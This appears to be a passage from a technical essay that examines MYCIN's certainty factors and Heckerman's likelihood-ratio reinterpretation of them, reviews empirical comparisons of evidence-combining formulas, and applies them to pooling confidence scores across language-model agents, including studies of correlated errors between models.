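In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), David Heckerman showed that the formulas contradict the definition. His example has a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, a finding with a CF of 0.7 and another with a CF of −0.5. By the definition, the first finding removes 70% of the doubt, which raises the probability to 0.82, and the second then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer in either order, so it can't be combining the quantities that the definition describes.

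Heckerman's solution was to drop the definition and keep the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted. For example, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, and a factor of 0 should change nothing. He also required equal and opposite factors to cancel, which they had noted only as a consequence of their formula. He proved that any measure with these properties that depends only on the prior and the posterior must be a likelihood ratio on some other scale. With λ for the likelihood ratio, the scale that reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly is:

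CF = (λ − 1) ÷ λ if λ is at least 1

CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1

For supporting evidence, a likelihood ratio of λ corresponds to a CF of 1 − 1/λ, so ratios of 2 and 10 correspond to CFs of 0.5 and 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to get 20, which corresponds to a CF of 0.95. MYCIN's formula gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45, which is also 0.95. The two agree because MYCIN's formula multiplies the values of 1 − CF, which are the reciprocals of the ratios.

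Van Melle's formula for combining conflicting evidence passes the same test. A CF of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 10, and a CF of −0.5 to a ratio of 0.5. The product of the ratios is 5, which corresponds to a CF of 0.8, and van Melle's formula gives the same result: (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The subtraction he replaced would have given 0.4. He made the change for practical reasons, but it happened to bring MYCIN into line with Bayes' rule.

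The new reading greatly changes what a factor means. The table shows the posterior probability that each of MYCIN's standard phrases would give a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1.

| MYCIN's phrase | CF | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, Heckerman's reading | Posterior, original definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly suggestive | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Suggestive | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Strongly suggestive | 0.8 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

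On Heckerman's reading, "strongly suggestive" evidence leaves this hypothesis more likely false than true. Raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.8 takes a likelihood ratio of 36, so an expert who chose a certainty factor of 0.8 to mean a probability of about 0.8 would have greatly understated the strength of the evidence.

### Independence when there are more than two possibilities

Multiplying likelihood ratios requires the findings to be conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. The second condition is harder to meet because "not streptococcus" covers many other organisms. Each finding changes which of them are likely, and therefore how likely the next finding is.

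Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, show this with three equally likely urns. Urn A holds equal numbers of black and white balls, urn B only white ones and urn C only black ones. Someone picks an urn and draws from it twice, putting the ball back each time. A black ball on the first draw is no evidence for urn A, because its probability is one half whether or not the urn is A. But if the first ball was white, the urn can't be C, and a black ball on the second draw proves that it is A. The CF that a black ball gives urn A is therefore 0 on the first draw and 1 after a white ball.

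Suppose exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, and the findings are independent given each hypothesis and given each negation. Johnson (1985) proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that at most one finding can then change the probability of any given hypothesis. Earlier authors had claimed that no finding could change any hypothesis's probability. Johnson refuted this with an example of four hypotheses, in which one finding changes the probabilities of only the first two and another changes those of only the other two.

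Johnson recommends keeping the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, but dropping the assumption that they are independent given its negation. For example, two instruments that measure the same quantity may make independent errors around its true value. If we know only that the value isn't 20, the two readings still tend to agree, because both depend on the true value.

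As Heckerman points out, Shortliffe and Buchanan developed certainty factors to avoid the assumptions of earlier diagnostic programs, including the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given each diagnosis. But their formula requires that assumption and a stronger one, and the two are essentially impossible to satisfy together when a program chooses among several organisms, as MYCIN does. The same problem applies to an agent that tracks five possible causes of a software failure and multiplies the odds of each cause separately as clues arrive. The agent should instead multiply each cause's probability by how likely the clue is given that cause, then rescale all five results to add up to 1.

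### Why an uncertain rule depends on the other rules

MYCIN's experts could write, read and criticise one rule at a time. Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish two properties that make this attractive. The first, which MYCIN's rules had, is that a developer can add or remove a rule without editing the others. The second is that adding or removing a rule doesn't affect whether the others are correct. Logical rules have both properties. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't meet, regardless of how someone learned that they are parallel or what else is true. With uncertain rules, the conclusion can depend on both the source of a belief and the other known facts.

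In the burglar alarm example, Heckerman gives Mr. Holmes a prior of 1 in 10,000 for a burglary. Dr. Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm is sounding as if it isn't, and Mrs. Gibbons is ten times as likely, which matches their certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9. After both calls, these figures give a probability of 17% that the alarm is sounding and only 0.16% that there has been a burglary. The certainty factor of 0.94 for a burglary is far too high as a probability, but it is nearly right as a change in belief, because it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 17 and the calls multiplied the odds by 16.

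Then Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and he hears a report of one on the radio. The probability that the alarm is sounding rises to 73%, but the probability of a burglary falls to 0.06% because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. The rule "if the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary" can't capture this, because it increases belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm increases, whatever the reason. With Heckerman's rules for the earthquake added, MYCIN's formulas would raise the certainty factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

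An extra rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary doesn't solve the problem. If neither neighbour had called, news of an earthquake should have no effect on Holmes's belief in a burglary, but the new rule would still lower it. To get every case right, Holmes would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news. Clancey ran into the same difficulty with his rules about rain. MYCIN's formula also cannot account for whether several news reports share a source.

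Fixed boosts in an agent pipeline have this fault too. Suppose a phishing detector raises an email's score because it failed a sender check, then finds that a mailing list forwarded the email. Forwarding explains the failure, so the program should remove most of the boost. A fixed penalty for forwarded mail would do that here, but it would also lower the scores of forwarded emails that passed the check.

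### Levels of belief used as changes in belief

If a rule's factor stands for a likelihood ratio, the expert has to supply a change in belief. Horvitz and Heckerman argue in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014, first circulated in 1985) that the builders of two influential medical systems asked experts for levels of belief and then treated the answers as changes in belief.

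According to Heckerman, the MYCIN team asked experts questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" An expert would naturally answer with their belief after seeing the evidence, rather than how much the evidence added to it. Shortliffe and Buchanan had encouraged this by remarking that a certainty factor is close to the posterior probability when the prior is small. Horvitz and Heckerman reply that a posterior depends on all the evidence so far, whereas MYCIN's formula requires a factor that stays the same regardless of earlier evidence. A number could be both a posterior and such a factor only if evidence never changed any probability.

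The other was INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a doctor should consider a disease as the explanation of a finding. The developers compared these ratings to posterior probabilities, yet the program added them up as if each were a separate weight.

The size of the error depends on a prior that nobody recorded. Suppose an expert says 0.7, meaning the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. MYCIN would use 0.7 as the certainty factor whatever the prior was. If the prior was 0.1, the likelihood ratio was 21 and the factor should be 0.95. If the prior was 0.5, the likelihood ratio was 2.3 and the factor should be 0.57. If the prior was 0.8, the evidence lowered the probability of the hypothesis and the factor should be −0.42.

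Philosophers had made the same mistake. Rudolf Carnap used "degree of confirmation" both for the probability of a hypothesis and for the increase in that probability, and apologised for it in the second edition of his book on the subject. Charles Peirce had already proposed a sound measure of change in 1878, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which he called the "weight of evidence".

Horvitz and Heckerman wrote about human experts, so applying their criticism to language models is an inference, though a straightforward one. A model's stated confidence of 0.70 is a level of belief, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right given the prompt and what it learned in training. Bayes' rule starts from one level of belief and then applies changes to it. A program can therefore start from the stated confidence and apply likelihood ratios for evidence the model hasn't seen, but it can't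 use the stated confidence as one of those changes.

Suppose a program prompts a model for its confidence after each of three searches, and the model outputs 0.70 every time. The second and third searches evidently didn't change its confidence, so the score should stay at 0.70. If the program combines the three numbers as certainty factors, it gets 1 − 0.3³, or 0.97.

The error can also lower a score. In the invoice example, the company has already paid 20% of the invoices, so the prior odds are 0.25. If the program treats the model's 0.70 as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, it arrives at a probability of 0.37. That is correct only if the 0.70 was based on even prior odds. If the 0.70 already reflects the 20%, the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9.3 and the probability should stay at 0.70. A developer who sees only the 0.70 can't tell which prior odds it was based on.

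Heckerman's remedy was to let doctors enter their belief before and after seeing a piece of evidence, so that the program could calculate the change. A pipeline could do the same with a model's confidence. If it rises from 0.60 before a search to 0.75 after it, the odds double from 1.5 to 3. But the result is only as reliable as the confidence values. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 slightly more than doubles the odds, yet it may mean very little if the model mostly uses three values.

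### Replies and remaining disputes

Buchanan and Shortliffe defended certainty factors as a "one-number calculus", and added that experts who could supply more precise estimates would hardly have needed such a calculus. This is a reasonable defence when the alternative is a method that needs a full table of probabilities. It is much weaker when the alternative is likelihood ratios, which also need only one number per rule, plus one prior for each hypothesis.

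A likelihood ratio also doesn't have to be hard to obtain. Adams thought most physicians weren't used to working with ratios, but Heckerman suggests asking them to imagine that a hypothesis has even odds and to say how probable the evidence would make it. An answer of 0.8 means odds of 4, and since the starting odds were 1, the likelihood ratio is also 4. Heckerman also cites research in which doctors preferred judging how often a disease causes a symptom to judging how strongly the symptom points to the disease. MYCIN's rules required the second judgement, which also depends on how common the disease and the alternative diagnoses are.

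Heckerman's interpretation isn't unique, because other scales also have the properties he started from. One of them, (λ − 1) ÷ (λ + 1), combines 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.97 instead of 0.95. The results are close, but a factor of 0.5 stands for a likelihood ratio of 2 on Heckerman's scale and 3 on this one. Nothing in MYCIN's records shows which scale the experts had in mind, and most of them were probably thinking of neither.

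The probabilistic interpretation also fits some of MYCIN's formulas better than others. In 1985, Heckerman wrote that the formula for passing belief from one rule to the next could not be interpreted probabilistically. His later article calls the formula a close approximation. It is close for Holmes's two phone calls but not for the earthquake.

Van der Gaag's 1988 report, *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, describes Heckerman's work as a counterproposal and sets it aside to test the model against its original definition. She too finds that some parts agree with probability theory and others don't. Schocken and Kleindorfer (1989), however, in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, credit Heckerman's interpretation with most of what was then known about whether certainty factors are valid. The disagreement is partly about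 what to explain. Heckerman's likelihood ratios explain why the combining formula works when it does, but they don't preserve the meaning Shortliffe and Buchanan gave the numbers.

In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (1986), Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz describe the original certainty factor model as self-inconsistent and the repaired one as a special case of probability theory with extra independence assumptions. They rely on a proof by the physicist R. T. Cox, who started from a few properties that a measure of belief should have, such as using a single number for each belief and giving equivalent claims equal belief. Cox showed that any measure with these properties must follow the rules of probability, apart from a change of scale. Someone who rejects probability therefore has to say which property to give up. Some rival theories, for example,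 don't assign a belief to every claim, but Shortliffe and Buchanan hadn't set out to give up any of the properties.

Despite his objections, Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well. He thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he warned that the same model could not do as well in many other fields.

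## How much the combining rule changed the results of expert systems

In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on its certainty factors. They rounded the factor on every rule to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation. A scale with five intervals allows only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a scale with two intervals allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

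| Intervals | Lists of organisms that changed, out of ten | Treatments that changed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even rounding to two intervals, which changed nine of the ten lists of organisms, would have left treatment the same for seven patients. Rounding that coarsely turns a factor of 0.2 into 0 and a factor of 0.8 into 1, so weak rules have no effect and strong rules are treated as certain. Rounding to five or ten intervals is a milder test than it looks, because MYCIN's factors clustered around 0.2 and 0.8, and both values stay the same.

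The team had several explanations. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and the conditions of a rule were often certain, so multiplying factors along a chain changed little. Many conclusions rested on a single rule, so MYCIN needed its combining formula for only a few key conclusions. And because one drug often works against many organisms, MYCIN could still prescribe the right drug when its list of organisms was wrong.

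Clancey and Cooper changed the factors but kept the formula, so they didn't test whether another formula would have given different advice. They also compared MYCIN's output with its own earlier output, not with the correct treatment. Victor Yu had insisted in 1976 that his meningitis rules were sensitive to the factors. The lists of organisms partly support his claim, but the treatments mostly don't.

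Later researchers found that programs built on probabilities also tolerate rough numbers. In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random errors to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. Even large errors had little effect on the average probability that the networks gave to the patients' actual diseases. One reason is that the correct probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, where such errors barely change them. Another is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a pipeline that acts on each case separately.

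The direction of errors in the probabilities can also matter. *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models* (Druzdzel and Onisko) found that a network for liver disorders lost less accuracy when its probabilities were too extreme than when they were too cautious or randomly wrong.

### Three formulas with the same numbers

Even when rough numbers are good enough, a rough formula for combining them may not be. David Heckerman worked on Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists distinguish 51 diseases of the lymph nodes. His team once changed its formula without telling the expert who had supplied its medical knowledge. After running several cases, the expert exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" The expert's reaction gave Heckerman reason to doubt the argument, made by some researchers at workshops in the 1980s, that the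 choice of formula made no real difference in large systems.

Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988, followed this up with a formal test. All three methods used the expert's estimates of how common each disease was and how often it produced each finding:

- **Simple Bayes** multiplies each disease's prior by the probability of every finding given that disease, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
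- **Odds-likelihood** multiplies each disease's prior odds by likelihood ratios that compare it with all the other diseases together, then rescales. The multiplication is equivalent to MYCIN's formula if certainty factors stand for likelihood ratios.
- **Naive Dempster-Shafer**, which takes its name from a rival theory of belief, calculates the probability of a disease given each finding alone. It then combines these probabilities with MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence, as if each were a change in belief.

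Heckerman picked 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to the expert, and a trainee recorded the findings. He excluded two in which the expert found the list of findings confusing and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood gave every disease a probability of zero. For the other 24, the expert saw the three methods' results in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how well each matched his own beliefs.

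A second measure accounted for the harm a misdiagnosis would do to the patient. Treating a viral infection as cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of needless antibiotics, whereas missing Hodgkin's disease can cut the chance of a cure from 90% to under 20%. The expert valued each possible misdiagnosis in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. The last column below gives the average harm beyond that of the best diagnosis according to the expert's own probabilities. Heckerman weighted the ratings and the harm by how common each disease was.

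| Method | Expert's rating | Best diagnosis chosen, out of 24 | Extra harm in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Using naive Dempster-Shafer instead of simple Bayes was therefore as bad for the average patient as an extra 1% risk of death. Heckerman gives two explanations. The probability of a disease given one finding already includes the disease's prior, so combining many such probabilities counts the prior many times. If a disease has a prior of 0.1 and ten findings have no bearing on it, its probability should stay at 0.1, but the formula raises it to 0.65. The formula also ignores evidence against a disease, because a finding that rules the disease out contributes 0 and leaves the score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that ignoring opposing evidence did more damage than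 overcounting the priors.

Even this method chose the best diagnosis in half the cases, so someone who checked only its top answers would not have known how bad its numbers were.

The difference between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood is much less clear. Heckerman calls the gap in their ratings significant, but its significance level was 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The measure of harm showed no difference between them. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so a moderate change in these probabilities would rarely have affected the patient.

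Odds-likelihood tended to spread probability more evenly than simple Bayes. Suppose three diseases are equally likely, and a patient has ten findings that each occur in 80% of people with disease A, 60% with B and 20% with C. Simple Bayes gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05. Odds-likelihood compares B with A and C together, so every finding counts slightly in B's favour, and A gets 0.57 and B 0.43. Both methods rank A first, but a program with a threshold of 0.90 would act only on the simple Bayes result.

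In five cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood result. According to Heckerman, this was because some of Pathfinder's findings were related, so simple Bayes counted the same evidence more than once and gave overconfident results. Odds-likelihood also overcounted the evidence, but it tended to spread the probability, which partly offset the error.

All these results measure agreement with one expert, not whether the diagnoses were correct. The same expert supplied the probabilities, so the study shows which formula best reproduced his judgement from his own estimates. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields.

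### Patients with several diseases

Pathfinder assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and rescaled the probabilities to a fixed total, so raising one disease's probability lowered the others. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013), a study from 1993, examined what happens when patients can have several diseases. It used 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which autopsies had established the diagnoses. Its estimates came from Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic system with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

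They compared three models. Simple Bayes again assumed exactly one disease. The multimembership model, which is equivalent to MYCIN's formula, updated the odds of each disease separately and didn't rescale the results. In the noisy-OR model, each disease a patient has can independently cause each finding. If one disease already explains a fever, the fever is weaker evidence for the others.

The first patient had 51 recorded findings and, according to the autopsy, four diseases. Of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR model ranked most likely, it gave five a probability above 0.5, simple Bayes gave none, and the multimembership model gave 43. At least 39 of those 43 were wrong. In the multimembership model, each finding raised the probability of every disease that could cause it, and nothing lowered the others once one disease accounted for the finding. Heckerman and Shwe had expected an error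 in this direction, but its size surprised them.

The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall but was unreliable, ranking the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. Simple Bayes, which assumes that a patient has only one disease, did better in some cases where that was true. The noisy-OR model took up to three hours per case on a computer of the time, while the other two took less than a second.

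### Choosing numbers for each formula

A formula can also fail because people struggle to choose suitable numbers for it. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (2013), Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues trained 60 employees of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine was faulty 90% of the time when both readings were high, 20% when only one was, and 10% when neither was. Each person then built a small expert system using one of six methods, and could test and adjust it until satisfied.

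When the two readings agreed, the systems were right in 84% to 93% of test cases, whatever the method. When only one reading was high, systems using MYCIN's formulas were right in 31% of cases, and systems modelled on PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration program that used likelihood ratios, were right in 26%. The best method, at 74%, used direct estimates of the probability of a fault under each of the four combinations of readings. Always answering "working" would have been right about 80% of the time.

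The builders were better at diagnosis than their systems. During training, those who later used MYCIN's or PROSPECTOR's formulas had been no more likely than the others to diagnose a fault from one high reading. Vaughan and colleagues suggest that these builders struggled to choose numbers that worked both for one high reading and for two. The machine's probabilities show how this can happen. One high reading raises the odds of a fault from 1/9 to 1/4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Applying that ratio twice gives a probability of 0.36 when both readings are high, but the true probability is 0.90. Unless the builder writes a separate rule for the combination, the only way to reach 0.90 is to inflate the numbers for the single readings, and then one high reading causes a false alarm.

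PROSPECTOR's poor result suggests that likelihood ratios don't fix every fault of certainty factors. The ratios still have to be right, and a separate ratio for each clue can't represent clues that matter mainly in combination.

Certainty factors may even be easier to choose than probabilities when there is little evidence to combine. Mitchell, Harp and Simkin (2013), in *A Knowledge Engineer's Comparison of Three Evidence Aggregation Methods*, trained 54 students to guess a block's colour from its shape, then asked them to express what they had learned as numbers. Given one shape, systems built from the students' certainty factors correctly judged which of two colours was more likely 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those built from probabilities. When the systems had to guess the colour of a whole bag of blocks from a sample of shapes, those using probabilities improved faster as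 the sample grew, while those using certainty factors stopped improving at about five blocks. However, the differences were small, and the gap between the two became statistically significant only at 40 blocks.

### Simulations with known answers

Simulations can separate errors caused by a formula from errors caused by the people who choose its numbers. *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems* (Wise, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) tested formulas on 109 randomly generated problems, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. For each problem, a computer searched for the numbers that made each formula as accurate as possible. MYCIN's formula had an average error of 0.048, the same as a weighted sum of the evidence. A formula with one more number than the sum, to account for the two pieces of evidence occurring together, had an error of 0.006.

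This is some of the best evidence for simple addition, which worked as well as MYCIN's more elaborate formula when there were two clues and the amounts were well chosen. But the computer set a new starting value and new weights for every problem, whereas a pipeline with fixed boosts adds the same amounts whatever the starting score. Wise and colleagues also didn't test problems with more than two clues.

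Correcting one fault in a formula can make its results worse if another fault had been cancelling it out. *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013) scored MYCIN's formulas on small sets of rules, where 1 meant a perfect match with probability theory and 0 was no better than random guessing. MYCIN's worst score, 0.52, came from a set in which several rules supported one conclusion. The main cause was that MYCIN ignored a rule when its condition was probably false, even if that should have counted against the conclusion. A version that corrected only this scored 0.997 on the same set, so the combining formula was not the main problem. On some other sets, the corrected version scored close to 0. It still used only one of a rule's several conditions, so it changed its conclusions too much when the conditions gave conflicting evidence.

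A crude method can look safe because it seldom reaches a decision. *Robust Inference Policies* (Lehner, 2013) simulated 1,000 problems with four pieces of evidence each and added errors to the probabilities. It compared a full Bayesian calculation with a tally that added a point for each strong item of evidence for a hypothesis and subtracted one for each strong item against it. At one moderate level of error, 13.4% of the tally's decisions were wrong, compared with 14.9% of the Bayesian calculation's. But the tally's score crossed a decision threshold in only about 40% of cases, compared with 85% for the Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian calculation also separated true hypotheses from false ones better, so a stricter threshold might have made it at least as safe.

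### When the formula matters in a pipeline

Many agent pipelines lack the features that protected MYCIN from flaws in its combining rule. MYCIN's conclusions often rested on one rule, whereas Triage Warden's phishing example adds six amounts to a starting score, so the result depends heavily on how they are combined. A drug chosen for the wrong organism may still cure the patient, but quarantining a legitimate email is a mistake. MYCIN also kept a group of leading candidates based mostly on their relative scores, while a gate at 0.90 depends on the score's absolute value.

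The formula also matters when several explanations can be true at once. An agent that separately scores ten possible causes of the same error messages may assign high confidence to most of them, as the multimembership model did with its 43 diseases. A crude formula may do little harm if one strong signal is enough to decide most cases, or if a person uses the scores only to choose what to read first.

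A developer can test how much the boost amounts and the formula affect an agent's actions by adapting Clancey and Cooper's experiment. The developer reruns a batch of logged cases with rounded boosts, then with a different formula, and counts how many actions change. If few do, there is little reason to debate the exact amounts, but the developer still has to check the actions against what turned out to be true.

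## Pooling confidence from several agents, samples or sources

A pipeline also needs a combining formula when it has several confidence scores for the same claim. The scores may come from different models, repeated runs of one model, or agents that each read a different document. The table applies five common rules to the scores of three agents that all accept a claim with a confidence of 0.7.

| Rule | What the program computes | Result |
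|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Share of agents that back the winning answer | 1.00 |
| Average | Mean of the confidences | 0.70 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Total confidence behind the winning answer, divided by the total behind all answers | 1.00 |
| Agreement bonus | Average plus a fixed amount, here 0.10 | 0.80 |
| One minus the product of the doubts | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.97 |

Voting is mainly a way to choose an answer, but programs often reuse the share of votes as a confidence score. gstack gives an agreement bonus of one point to a bug that two reviewers both report.

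Weighting votes by confidence can let several unsure agents outvote a confident one. If two agents accept a claim at 0.6 and a third rejects it at 0.95, the claim wins by 1.2 to 0.95. With even prior odds and independent evidence, Bayes' rule would give the claim odds of 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 19, or a probability of about 0.11.

### The product of the doubts

The last rule in the table is MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence, applied to probabilities. If five agents each assign a claim a probability of 0.3, the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, even though every agent rated the claim more likely false than true. No agent can lower the result, because even a confidence of 0.01 raises it slightly.

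The formula is correct for a different problem. If five independent searches each have a 30% chance of finding a document, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.83. But a claim doesn't get five chances to be true because five agents judge it. The method that Pathfinder's expert rated 0.03 out of 10 has the same flaw.

### Pooling opinions that share a prior

Suppose the agents start from the same prior and each then sees its own evidence. An agent's stated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its evidence, so dividing the stated odds by the prior odds recovers that ratio. If the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

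pooled odds = prior odds × (agent 1's odds ÷ prior odds) × (agent 2's odds ÷ prior odds) × …

A confidence of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7/3, or 2.33. If the prior is 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so three agents at 0.7 give pooled odds of 2.33³ = 12.7, or a probability of 0.93. If the prior is already 0.7, each agent's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information about the claim, so the pooled probability stays at 0.7.

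| Shared prior | Five agents at 0.3 | Three agents at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | <0.0001 | 0.14 |
| Product of the doubts, any prior | 0.83 | 0.97 |

No rule that receives only the agents' confidences can be right in every row, because the right answer also depends on the prior. If the prior is 0.9, three agents at 0.7 have each found evidence against the claim, and together they make it improbable. If the prior is 0.1, five agents at 0.3 have each found evidence for the claim, and the product of the doubts gives 0.83, which is too low. That rule is right for the five agents only if the prior is about 0.19, and for the three agents only if it is about 0.37.

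All of this assumes that the agents have separate evidence. If the three agents are copies that have read the same evidence, their three opinions count as one, and the pooled probability is 0.7 whatever the prior, which is also what averaging gives. In the invoice example, both models presumably read the same invoice, so averaging 0.80 and 0.90 to get 0.85 was reasonable. If they had examined independent evidence, the pooled probability would have been 0.99, given the prior of 0.2.

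Real agents usually fall somewhere between copies and independent observers. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) estimated where they fall in this range. They had 30 pairs of open models discuss questions, calibrated each model's confidence and added the log odds, which amounts to assuming a prior of 0.5. They then multiplied the total by a discount fitted on labelled answers. When two agents agree, a discount of 1 means treating them as independent, and 0.5 means treating them as copies.

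The median fitted discount was 0.65, closer to the value for copies of one agent than to the value for independent agents. With that discount, two agents that are each 0.7 confident get a pooled confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.84. For stated confidence, the discount cut the ECE of one pooling method from 0.112 to 0.063 and left the ranking of answers almost unchanged. The discount also corrects for other errors of scale, such as a wrong prior, so 0.65 doesn't reflect only how much the agents' evidence overlapped.

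### One source behind several reports

Heckerman illustrates shared evidence with news of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Someone hears radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died from the fallout, and becomes much more confident that this is true. When they learn that all three reports came from the same source, their confidence should drop. Certainty factors give the same result whether or not the reports share a source.

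Suppose the source's statement has a likelihood ratio of 4, or a certainty factor of 0.75. Counting three reports of it separately gives a combined factor of 0.98, or a likelihood ratio of 64. With a prior of 0.1, that makes the probability 0.88, but the single source justifies only 0.31. A second report can help confirm that the first outlet didn't invent the statement, but no number of repetitions can be stronger evidence than the statement itself.

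A pipeline has the same problem when three agents search the web and find three articles based on one press release. The program can catch some of these cases by tracing each article to its origin and counting each origin once. Overlap in training data is much harder to trace, because the models were trained on the same pages before the pipeline ran.

### How often models make the same mistake

If two agents check a false claim, the chance that both accept it depends on how often each one errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. With *e*₁ and *e*₂ as the shares of false claims that each agent accepts and *ρ* as the correlation between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

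both accept = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

If two agents each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they jointly accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal states, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

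*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing the models in a panel with more accurate ones may make the panel less diverse.

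Later studies found the same problem on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

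If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges are worth about *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6.

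The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped. The reference answers were majority verdicts from 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

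Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. When that happens, no rule for choosing among their answers can find the right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that pairwise correlations understated the rate of these shared failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in areas such as open-ended mathematics and code.

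A developer without labelled answers can count some of the mistakes that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, both must have accepted a false one. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower limit on the number of shared mistakes.

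### Agreement as a sign of correctness

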